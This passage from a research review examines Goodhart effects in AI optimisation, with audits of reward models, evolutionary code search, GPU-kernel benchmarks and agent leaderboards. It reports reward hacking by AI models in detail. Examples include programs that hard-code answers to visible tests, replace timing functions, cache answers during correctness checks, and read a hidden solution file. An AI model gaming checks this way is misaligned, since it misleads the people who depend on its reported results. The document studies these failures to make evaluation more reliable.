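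In the second case, true value is exponential with a mean of 1, the error is heavy-tailed, and the candidates with the lowest true value tend to have the largest errors, which produces the strong form. With one choice of parameters, the average true value is about 0.01 above a score of 10 and about 0.0001 above a score of 100. If the error were of the same kind but independent of true value, that average would settle at about 1. Oddly, a lighter tail on the error makes true value sink faster. Majka and El-Mhamdi chose this dependence because they could solve it, but exploits such as the ReLU program resemble it.

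A searcher who doesn't know the joint distribution can't tell which case applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. It also suggests that the strong form is plausibly the default, but the formal results don't establish this, because the benign form is also a theorem under its own assumptions. The claim about locating the breaking point in advance is more convincing, but a searcher might still find it afterwards by checking the top scorers with a different evaluator.

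### Feedback in evolutionary search

The candidates in the table are independent, but evolutionary search builds new candidates from earlier ones. A language model edits an existing program, the evaluator scores the result, and the system chooses the next programs to edit mainly from the high scorers. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known system of this kind.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) argue in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that a single exploit with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its descendants fill the population, making the rest of the search close to worthless. The settings of their own system, Vesper, show how this could happen. Vesper keeps five separate populations ("islands") of at most five programs each, and 70% of the time it draws the parent from the top fifth by score, which on a full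 island is a single program.

Goldberg and Deb's *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* calculates how many generations the best individual needs to take over a population of *n* if the algorithm only copies individuals and never alters them. Under a common rule that ranks individuals and gives the best one two offspring, the takeover takes about log₂ n + log₂(ln n) generations, regardless of the size of the best individual's lead. For a population of 256, that is between 10 and 11 generations.

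Under the other common rule, which gives offspring in proportion to score, the size of a program's lead matters a great deal. If one program out of 256 scores 374 and the others score 1, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives its copies 59% of the next generation and 99.8% of the one after. Real systems also alter the programs, which slows a takeover if the edits break the exploit. But *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) proves a similar result that allows for alterations, on a standard test problem with two peaks. Once one individual is far enough ahead, its descendants almost always fill the population before any other line can catch up.

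*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely an exploit can spread during a search. It tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination of method and task, and compared the results with programs that the same model wrote independently. In one task, the goal was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The best evolved program scored about five times as high as the independent ones, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. In the worst-affected run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score.

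The exploit was the final winner in only 3 of the 120 runs on that task, but it produced the study's largest advantage over independent sampling, a ratio of 5.06. That ratio dropped to 1.02 when Oved and colleagues removed the exploits and equalised the compute. The next largest ratio, 1.33, came from a geometry task whose evaluator checks the output, and they found no exploits there.

Vesper's own results are less supportive. The task was to place 26 circles in a square of side 1 so as to maximize the sum of their radii. No radius can exceed 0.5, so the sum cannot exceed 13. With a strong model and no exploit detection, the highest recorded score was above ten billion. When Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3, the best remaining packing scored 2.63599, the same as the best one found with detection on, so the exploits had inflated the top score without harming the search.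 This is weak evidence because there were only two runs per setting. Vesper also keeps separate islands and draws 30% of parents from lower scorers, and either may have protected the programs that did not use exploits.

### Where the argument weakens

Even a rare fault is likely to turn up if the search is long enough. If one candidate in 100,000 triggers a fault, a search through 500 candidates has only a 0.5% chance of finding one that does. The chance passes 50% at about 69,000 candidates, and automated searches can be that long. The rate also depends on which model is searching. In Vesper, a strong model produced exploits in 8% to 17% of its programs when detection was on, and a cheaper model from the same company produced none. When Oved and colleagues repeated the scheduling task with a different model, none of the 118 winning programs they checked used the exploit.

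The gain from a fault may also be capped. If spurious gains in the table could not exceed 20%, a fault would produce the winner in 1.6% of searches through 10 candidates and in fewer than one in a thousand searches through 500. More search would then reduce the problem, because the best genuine gains would exceed the largest gain a fault could produce. Evaluators can impose such a cap by rejecting impossible results. The evaluator that Oved and colleagues used for circle packing validates its output, and none of the winners they checked was an exploit, although the task is similar to the one on which Vesper recorded ten billion. Clipping high scores is a cruder method. Kwa and colleagues warn that where true value is heavy-tailed, as with the profits of a trading program, clipping removes the reason to pursue rare large successes.

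Finally, the search may be unable to reach the fault. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the language model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. Such limits work only if the search software enforces them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is short. Two of four early runs matched the score of a model with unlimited memory, because the programs skipped the step that trims the selection to fit and the evaluator didn't count the entries they kept. A later exploit altered code that was supposed to be off limits but that the search software had left editable.

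Fixing an evaluator's faults before a search helps only with the faults somebody has thought of. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes an AI critic that reviewed each evaluator before the search and caught many common loopholes. Exploits still emerged often during the search. In one, the program created a new type of list and redefined what "length" meant.

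## Controlled experiments that compare the score with the true value

The theory does not determine what kind of errors real evaluators make. Experiments can help if they measure the same candidates twice, once with an easily computed score that guides the search and once with a more trusted score that the search does not use.

### A large model in place of human judges

Most later work follows the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published in 2022. They studied *reward models*, the scoring models that developers use when they train on human feedback. Collecting enough human judgements to measure true quality would have cost too much, so they treated the "gold" score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as the true value. They used this model to pick the better answer in each of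 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. The smaller models' scores were the proxies that guided the search.

The search used best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model step by step so that its answers get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

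Gao and colleagues measured search pressure by the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score climbs, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The experimenters derived the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000.

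The decline can be very gradual. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers. It is still 1.16 at 60,000 answers and returns to zero only at about 200 billion. Someone who ran such a search without a gold score would see only the proxy score rising.

The gold score declined less when the proxy was larger or had more training data, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The penalty on drift discussed in the previous section had only the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at any given amount of drift, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

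These curves support the strict shrinkage claim. The proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*, while the gold score's gain per unit of *d* kept falling, so the larger the claimed gain, the smaller the fraction of it that was real. But the curves are averages over many answers, so we can't tell from them whether every answer in a search is somewhat overrated or a few are worthless and the rest are fine. They therefore don't show what share of the gains is spurious.

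### Why the gold score falls

With independent, bell-shaped noise, the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of every rise in the proxy score, as in the shrinkage formula, so it would not decline. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where the search reaches answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. This is a plausible reading of the curves, but they didn't test it separately.

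Heavy-tailed error is another possible explanation, since the theorems in the previous sections show that it can eliminate the gain from selection. To see whether real reward models have such errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one called Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens (word fragments), and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores on random strings and Starling's on the written texts both looked like bell curves, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

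They also used an optimisation method to look for strings with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's usual output, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average score, whereas in the catastrophic case a tiny divergence produces an enormous score.

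So the tails were mostly light, which makes the theory harder to reconcile with the observed decline, because the gold score should have kept rising if the error was light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on true value, because the features that fool a proxy also tend to make an answer worse. The best-of-n formula also suggests this dependence, since it eventually takes the gold score below its starting level, though the formula may not hold that far. Independent error could not cause such a drop, whether heavy-tailed or not, because a better answer always needs less luck to reach a given proxy score.

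The measurements don't rule out heavy tails. They cover the total score, not the error in it, and a sample of 16,000 texts would probably not include a fault that occurs in one text in a million. Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10^2000 possible strings, and that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### Small worlds where the true reward is known exactly

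In a small enough artificial world, the experimenter can write down the true reward and calculate the best behaviour exactly, instead of relying on a gold model that can be wrong. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues did this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) for grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew two reward functions at random, called one the true reward, and blended them in different proportions to make proxies that ranged from nearly right to unrelated. They then increased the optimisation pressure on each proxy.

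The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points in all. This figure includes drops of any size. It depends on how many poor proxies the experimenters chose to include, so it is not an estimate for any real system. But these worlds contain no bugs or bad luck, so the decline can happen without either.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. Every policy corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Optimising a proxy moves the policy through the solid in the proxy's direction, which at first also increases the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path meets a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may reduce the true reward while still increasing the proxy. If the proxy and true directions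 are close enough, both lead to the same corner, where the true reward is also at its maximum.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) identifies four ways the winner's average true value can change as n grows in best-of-n sampling. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's theorem states that this average changes direction at most once, but the theorem needs a condition that the paper leaves out, which is that a candidate's true value changes direction at most once as its score increases. Suppose that the only good candidates are those in the top 10% by score, excluding those between the top 1% and the top 0.001%, which are worthless. The winner's average true value then rises, falls and rises again as n grows, so a searcher who has passed one peak can't be sure that there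 isn't another.

### Trying again until the test passes

Many searches use a pass-or-fail test instead of a scale of scores. For example, a program may write code until something passes the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that faulty tests limit the accuracy of this method, no matter how many attempts the program makes.

Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of being correct and a probability *q* of being wrong but passing anyway. The search ends at the first pass, so the probability that the final answer is correct is

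p / (p + q)

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so making more attempts raises the chance that something passes without making a pass more trustworthy. If *p* is 20% and *q* is 5%, the ceiling is 80%.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with rather limited tests. Extended versions of both have many more tests, and they counted a program as correct if it passed those. One program that wrongly passed the original tests was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

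Weaker models produced false passes at a higher rate. For some of them, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

The share of passes that were false also rose with the number of attempts allowed. Each attempt is as good as the last, but easy problems are usually passed early, so later passes come mostly from hard problems, where a pass is more often false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the problems are easy (*p* = 50%, *q* = 1%) and half are hard (*p* = 1%, *q* = 2%). False passes make up 6% of all passes after one attempt per problem, 15% after ten and 34% in the long run.

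If a false pass does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts in this example is three, even if attempts use no resources. In the experiment, the best number at that ratio was five or fewer for all four models shown. In some model families, the share of passes that were false rose much more slowly, which allowed more attempts at lower ratios of harm to good. This limit doesn't apply to an evaluator that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a program that checks formal proofs.

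### Experiments with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the OpenAI design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of training comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000, and drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score across all values of *n*. This peak grew in line with the square root of log *M*, which increases by only about 40% over that range. The fit was very close (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but log *M* fit almost as well (0.990). The pattern also held, though slightly less closely, when a third of the labels were wrong.

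Their theory gives a reason for such slow growth. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. If true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 2*M* answers lies at most about σ√(2 log 2*M*) above the average. Even a method that used the data perfectly couldn't do better, so searching beyond that point raises only the score. The theory assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third, whereas real reward models generalise to new answers. Aouad and colleagues' main result is about the peaks, so it doesn't show how far the gold score falls afterwards.

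The amount of data may matter less than which answers it covers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result depends on the proxy's accuracy among the highest-value answers, not its overall accuracy. If so, an evaluator's average error rate is of little help in deciding whether to believe a record.

The rise and fall also occurs when a model grades answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions and tested it on a different medical benchmark. Its gold score there peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

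But a fallible judge doesn't always lead to an exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports 36 main training runs in which another model's verdict was the only reward, and the experimenters recorded an exploit in only 12 of them. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 attempts per step. Every ten steps, the experimenters counted answers that the judge accepted although the gold label marked them wrong. They recorded an exploit when one family of such answers rose at least five percentage points above its starting share at two checks in a row, so the judge's initial mistakes did not count.

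In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. Nearly all agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

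One run shows how a search can discard real progress for a large false gain. The task was to write a C compiler, and the search built on whichever candidate scored highest on the visible tests. It first produced a working compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a program that recognised each visible test and printed a stored answer. The search selected this program because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

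Such exploits were rare in SpecBench. More often, an agent built features that worked alone but not together. For example, one database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Longer searches did not close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

### Share of spurious gains by length of search and by size

The closest thing to a direct test of the rising-share claim is an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, which they include as an appendix. Three models optimised 43 pieces of graphics-chip code from KernelBench over 100 steps. The visible score was the speedup of the code on its own, and the hidden one was the training speed of a whole AI model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible speedup but no hidden one rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. (The study also describes these figures as the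 gap between the visible and hidden success rates, which need not be the same thing.)

Some of these gains are not spurious in the sense used here. If a piece of code takes up 2% of training time, making it twice as fast saves 1% of the total, and timing noise could easily hide that saving even though the speedup is real. The figures therefore probably overstate the share of errors and exploits, but this alone would not explain why the share doubled as the search went on.

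The horizontal axis in that study is the length of the search. The rising-share claim is about the size of the gain, and none of these experiments plots the spurious share against size. There seems to be no published example elsewhere. Longer searches do produce larger claimed gains, so the result suggests that the spurious share rises with size, but the spurious gains at step 100 could be the small ones. Zhao and colleagues have a visible and a hidden speedup for each optimised program, so they could check this by sorting the programs by visible speedup and counting how many in each band had no hidden speedup.

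### How far to trust the trusted measure

A gold model is itself a proxy. OpenAI's gold and proxy models had the same architecture and may have made the same mistakes. When both models overrate an answer, it looks like a real gain, which makes the measured gap between the score and the true value too small. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point out that human labels can be wrong too. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback appeared to grasp a ball without actually doing so.

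Some newer experiments use several judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a criterion as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree that it is. Each judge's agreement with human graders was about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure, roughly the same as the agreement between human graders. The paper therefore calls the panel a stronger reference and "not ground truth".

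Hidden tests can also overstate the gap, or at least make its size debatable. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without reference to SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected. It passed more than 97% of the tests on valid programs that combined several features, so someone who only compiles correct code would hardly notice the fault.

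Other experimenters plant a fault so that they know when a model exploits it. The measured rate then depends on how well they hide the fault. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played the word-guessing game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. At the easiest of six difficulty levels the file was in plain view, and at the hardest it was encrypted and hidden among many folders. The rate of cheating fell at every step up in difficulty. Two of the models read the file in every run at the easiest level and in no run at the other five. Natural faults have no known difficulty level, so it is hard to use a rate from planted faults to forecast the rate on a real benchmark.

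## Audits of AI-written GPU programs that claim large speedups

A GPU kernel is a program that runs one operation, or a few combined, on a graphics chip. The field is informative because every gain is a number, searches keep many candidate kernels, and anyone with the right chip can retest them all.

### The unfair baseline cost more than the exploits

KernelBench's 250 problems come in three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete neural networks. In KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues first scored the seven models under the original rules, then corrected the baseline and the tests.

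They added one line of code to the baseline to switch on TF32, the hardware acceleration that KernelBench had left off. TF32 rounds numbers slightly and uses special circuits that can multiply matrices up to eight times faster. They also tested every program on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by -1, and no longer counted any program that failed one of the four tests.

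Before the corrections, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed, the highest of the seven models. Afterwards it averaged 0.88 times, slower than PyTorch, though it still beat PyTorch on 53% of the problems. The other six models averaged between 0.47 and 0.80 times.

| Problems | Affected by the baseline only | By the hidden tests only | By both | By neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single operations (100) | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
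| Chains of operations (100) | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| Complete networks (50) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| All 250 | 21.2% | 11.6% | 2.4% | 64.8% |

The baseline column is the number of problems where the correction at least halved some model's speedup. The hidden-test column is the number where some model's program passed the original test but failed a new one. Some of those failures are ordinary bugs rather than exploits. For example, one of GPT-5.5's programs computed a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which was accurate enough for inputs between 0 and 1 but not for inputs three times as large.

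The unfair baseline, an error rather than an exploit, inflated the average speedup more than the exploits did. On the chains of operations, correcting the baseline cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it by only another 0.03. Exploits mattered more on single operations such as ReLU, many of which involve no matrix multiplication.

This ranking also depends on the kind of average. Zhang and colleagues used the geometric mean, which gives extreme values little weight. The 374-fold ReLU program raises a geometric mean over about 245 problems by only 2.4%. It would raise an ordinary average by about 1.5, more than three times the whole claimed gain of 0.43. The unfair baseline inflated many results, but by a factor of eight at most. Exploits and flawed problems produced the few enormous speedups, so exploits are a bigger concern than the baseline for someone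 who looks only at the top of the list.

Even the corrected baseline was lenient, because it ran PyTorch one operation at a time, without the compiler that combines operations. A tuned baseline can be harder to beat than the compiler. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed one set of AI-written programs against both kinds of baseline. The programs were 11.2 times faster than code from PyTorch's compiler on the team's own chips, but only 4.47 times faster than the tuned baseline of an official benchmark. The compiler's slower code explains a factor of about 2.1 of the gap, and the higher clock speed of the team's chips explains the rest.

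Stricter tests can raise the average. When Zhang and colleagues cut the permitted numerical error to a tenth, GPT-5.5's average on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25, although no program had become faster. The tighter limit mostly rejected programs that add up very long lists of numbers, where harmless rounding errors accumulate, and those programs tended to be slow.

The models can also produce real gains. In BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the chains of operations. This average includes only programs that passed all four tests, which GPT-5.5 produced for 84.5% of the problems.

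### Four exploits that passed the corrected tests

Zhang and colleagues confirmed four exploits among the 453 programs that were still faster than PyTorch. The four had claimed speedups of 8.3, 4.3, 1.1 and 1.0 times. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the code.

The program with the 8.3-fold speedup is the one by Kimi K2.6 that multiplies by the wrong entries of a list. GPT-5.5 wrote the one with the 4.3-fold speedup, which computes running products along rows of 32,768 random numbers. On the test inputs, the product becomes so small within about 150 entries that the chip rounds it to zero, and the program then stops and leaves the rest of the row at zero. Gemini 3 Flash gained about 10% by replacing a normalisation step with a constant, which is correct unless a data cluster is empty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 2% by starting a network from zeros instead of random numbers,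 which makes no measurable difference after 512 steps.

It is debatable whether the running-product program belongs in this group. Once a product reaches exactly zero, multiplying it by any finite number leaves it at zero, so the program gives the right answer unless a later entry is infinite or not a number. But its speedup does not carry over to rows whose product never reaches zero, because the shortcut does not apply to them.

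The size of the speedup was a weak warning sign among these programs. Two of the four exploits gained almost nothing, and the correct GELU program had a larger speedup than any of them. These cases are still compatible with the claim that exploits make up a larger share of programs as speedups grow. If, to use invented numbers, 45 of the 453 programs ran more than four times faster than PyTorch and two of the exploits were among them, the exploit rate would be 4.4% in that group and 0.5% among the other 408. That difference would support the claim, but two exploits per group are too few to make either rate reliable.

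The overall rate of 0.9% is probably too low. Claude alone flagged eight more programs, which simplified a formula incorrectly but stayed within the permitted error. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly because they mishandled unusual inputs. Adding Claude's eight raises the rate to 2.6%, and adding all 42 raises it to 10%. Both models had also written some of the programs they judged, which may have made them lenient.

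### Legitimate specialisation

Both judges also flagged two programs that Zhang and colleagues kept. One, with a speedup of 2.2, loops over exactly 64 channels because the test problem has 64. The other, with a speedup of 1.7, assumes vectors of length 128, although the network's default is 512. Both programs give wrong answers at larger sizes.

Zhang and colleagues consider this normal engineering, because a fixed loop length lets the compiler plan the whole calculation in advance and keep intermediate values in the chip's fastest memory. They allow a program to rely on the dimensions of its inputs but not on their values, so their hidden tests change only the values. This rule suits people who compile a separate kernel for each size, but someone who reused the first program with 65 channels would get a wrong answer without warning.

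In a separate study, *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 28 models translate 30 standard numerical programs for a graphics chip, with no limit on time or cost, and met harder cases. One task was to find the shortest path between every pair of points in a network. The random distances included so many zeros that every shortest path had length zero, and four models took advantage of this. Another task, as its description stated, was to solve a system of equations whose matrix had diagonal entries that outweighed the others. Five models switched to a method that works well for such matrices but slows down or fails on other matrices.

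Zhang, Wu and colleagues recorded both as exploits, changed the inputs and reran every model. They required the new inputs to resemble real use and not to guarantee that a shortcut would win. The gain on the equation solvers was spurious if the purpose was to measure skill at solving general systems, though calling it an exploit seems harsh, since a good engineer would also choose a method that suits the stated problem.

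### Exploits during a search

The rate of 0.9% describes winning programs that had already passed two rounds of testing. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, instead counted exploits among everything that AI agents submitted during a search. SOL-ExecBench is a benchmark from the chip maker Nvidia with 235 problems taken from recent AI models, and the agents were writing fast programs to serve as its baselines. Automatic checks and an AI judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%:

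- 259 did arithmetic in a less precise number format than the problem called for.
- 134 replaced functions in the test software, such as the one that measures time.
- 100 moved work to a queue that the timer doesn't watch.
- 67 stored the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timing.
- The other 29 used rarer methods, such as skipping the calculation after passing the check once.

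One program recorded its steps so that the GPU could replay them quickly, which is normally a legitimate technique. The recording pass calculated and stored the right answer, but the work had gone to a different queue. The recording was therefore empty, and the timer measured replays that did nothing.

The largest group, reduced precision, is also the most debatable. Lin and colleagues permit it if the result meets a tight tolerance, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues accepted 66 very fast programs that did some of the work in lower-precision formats and still met the accuracy requirement. Without this group, the rejection rate in SOL-ExecBench falls to about 8%.

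Reduced precision can speed up a program only as much as the chip's faster circuits allow, but replacing the timer can make the reported speedup any size. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) says that some early runs reported speedups above 1,000 times because the test software reused its inputs, which let a program return a stored answer.

Other exploits produce no speedup. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, point out that a model in training can collect reward by copying PyTorch's own code, which gives a speedup of about 1.0. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists similar tricks, such as adding zeros and multiplying by ones so that a program seems to contain a custom kernel. These exploits earn reward when training rewards any correct kernel, however slow. A search for records would miss them, so the exploits among the largest gains are a biased sample,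 as is everything else there.

Programs that are simply wrong can be more common than exploits. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that KernelBench's own tests overestimated the rate of correct programs by 31% on single-operation problems. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, look for flaws in three programs per problem and write tests to expose them. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the programs published by Robert Lange and colleagues, who built the AI CUDA Engineer, an automated optimiser.

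Part of the trouble came from problems that hardly test anything. One asks for the mean of a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1, so the answer is the same for every list of a given length. Other programs had bugs that the test conditions didn't trigger. One program read past the end of its data whenever it ran with more parallel threads than there were numbers to process. The 31% includes both fast and slow programs, so it is not the rate of spurious speedups.

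Zhao and colleagues report the highest figure, finding that 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations across their whole earlier study sped up a piece of code in isolation but not the full AI model that used it. As before, some of these speedups were probably real but too small to show in the full model.

### No published breakdown by size

Nobody seems to have published the rate of exploits and errors at each size of claimed speedup for kernels either. Lin and colleagues sort their 589 rejections by method and by type of problem, but not by speedup. Their AI judge reads the code before it runs, so some exploits may never have been timed. To add the missing speedups, someone would have to run those exploits with the checks switched off.

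For Omokage, Zhang, Wu and colleagues inspected every program that ran faster than the chip's arithmetic and memory speeds seemed to allow. In the early round, the shortest-path exploits ran at 24 to 78 times this limit and the equation solvers at up to 54 times. In the final round, with new inputs, the team accepted 118 programs above the limit. Of these, 66 used shorter number formats, 37 kept data on the chip across several steps of a simulation, and 15 used a different algorithm.

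The fastest of the 118, written by Gemini 4 Neon, ran at 201 times the limit. The task was to simulate 662 steps of a simple smoothing process, and the program calculated their combined effect in one go. This is valid mathematics, though an application that needs the intermediate states couldn't use it. The figure also depends on the team's assumption that the data must travel to and from memory at every step, which lowered the limit for this problem by a factor of 26. Without that assumption, the program would have run at about 8 times the limit.

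Pooling the two rounds is crude, but it gives at most nine exploits and 118 genuine gains above the limit, so exploits make up at most about 7% of the total. At more than 20 times the limit, there were at least five exploits and at least two genuine gains. It may well be that the share of exploits rises with the size of the gain, although the largest gain was genuine.

Ordinary bugs seem to come mostly from models that write slower code. In Omokage's final round, 28 programs passed the main tests but failed on other permitted inputs, and 19 of them came from open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models generally wrote slower code, and the best of them averaged 0.32 times the limit, compared with 2.0 for Gemini 4 Neon. If larger claimed speedups for kernels are more often invalid, the cause is more likely to be exploits and flawed problems than bugs.

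### Large gains that passed hardened tests

No model in KernelBench-Verified beat the corrected baseline on average, but those tests date from May 2026 and didn't let the models test and revise their programs. Agents that can test and revise have since beaten code written by experts. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave an agent little more than an operation to implement and the instruction to beat existing code by at least 20%. They checked and timed every program themselves, ignoring the agent's measurements.

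For each input size, Chen and colleagues compared the agent's program with the fastest correct kernel from libraries that human experts maintain. The agent's programs were faster on eight of ten operations, with average speedups between 1.14 and 2.34 times, and slower on the other two. The researchers left out an eleventh operation because they had not verified its baseline. Each program handled a single input size, whereas a library has to handle many, so some of the advantage may come from specialisation.

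These gains are modest because the experts had already found most of the easy improvements. A tenfold gain over their code would be far more suspicious than a tenfold gain over plain PyTorch, which is sometimes very slow. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a program's speedup over PyTorch and how far it remained from the hardware's limit. Some programs ran ten times faster than PyTorch but could, in principle, have been another ten times faster.

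Qu and colleagues report much larger gains on SOL-ExecBench, where Nvidia's site checks and times every program itself. Their programs averaged 4.4 times the speed of the benchmark's tuned baseline over 209 problems. The gain was at least tenfold on 39 problems and at least a hundredfold on two of those. If most of these gains are genuine, a rule that dismissed every speedup of tenfold or more would reject dozens of real advances on this benchmark alone.

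Their search also produced exploits, which they caught by adding their own checks before submitting anything. They dropped one program that was correct for every input size but failed on extreme values, even though this cut their speed on that problem from 1.62 to about 0.48 times the baseline.

The largest gain was 1,062-fold, on a single operation. A perfect program would run about ten times faster than the baseline on a typical problem of this level, by the site's own estimate. The baseline for this problem may be exceptionally slow, so the gain could well be real, but it needs a second test more than any of the others.

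## Audits of leaderboards and capability measurements for AI agents

Unlike GPU kernels, AI agents are mostly scored out of 100, so the size of a gain is less useful for spotting false ones. An *agent* is an AI model that can use tools, for example by running commands on a computer. An agent benchmark gives the agent a fixed list of tasks, and a public leaderboard ranks the results.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the best-known benchmarks of this kind, has 89 tasks. Each task consists of an instruction, a prepared computer environment, a reference solution, tests that run after the agent stops, and limits on time and memory (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, *Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). The *harness*, or scaffold, is the software that connects the model to its tools. Companies enter the same models with different harnesses, so the leaderboard ranks combinations of model and harness. By late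 February 2026, it had 27 submissions with a total of 10,947 attempts, or four to five attempts per task for each submission (simonw, *Terminal Bench 2.0*, 2026).

### One or two tasks can decide first place

In September 2026, Harbor, which hosts the benchmark, listed 22 entries for a corrected version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The top entry scored 87.4% and the fifth 85.8%, each with a margin of error of more than one point. Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points, so using an exploit to pass two more tasks would have moved the fifth entry to first place.

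Spurious scores can therefore be overrepresented at the top of a leaderboard without being very large. Suppose that one entry in nine is inflated by 10 points, and that honest scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, about the spread on Harbor's list. Inflated entries then make up 11% of the leaderboard but about 42% of its top ninth. In this example, a high rank is a useful warning that a score may be inflated, but the size of the lead is not.

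### Cheating by the submitter and by the model

In 2026 the research group DebugML searched recorded agent runs for cheating and checked the suspicious ones. It reported cheating in at least 28 submissions to nine benchmarks, including the top three on Terminal-Bench 2.

If cheating had no effect on rank, all of the top three entries would have involved cheating only about 3% of the time, even if nine of the 27 entries had. But this calculation assumes that the auditors would have caught cheating just as easily further down the list. The count of 28 also doesn't give a rate.

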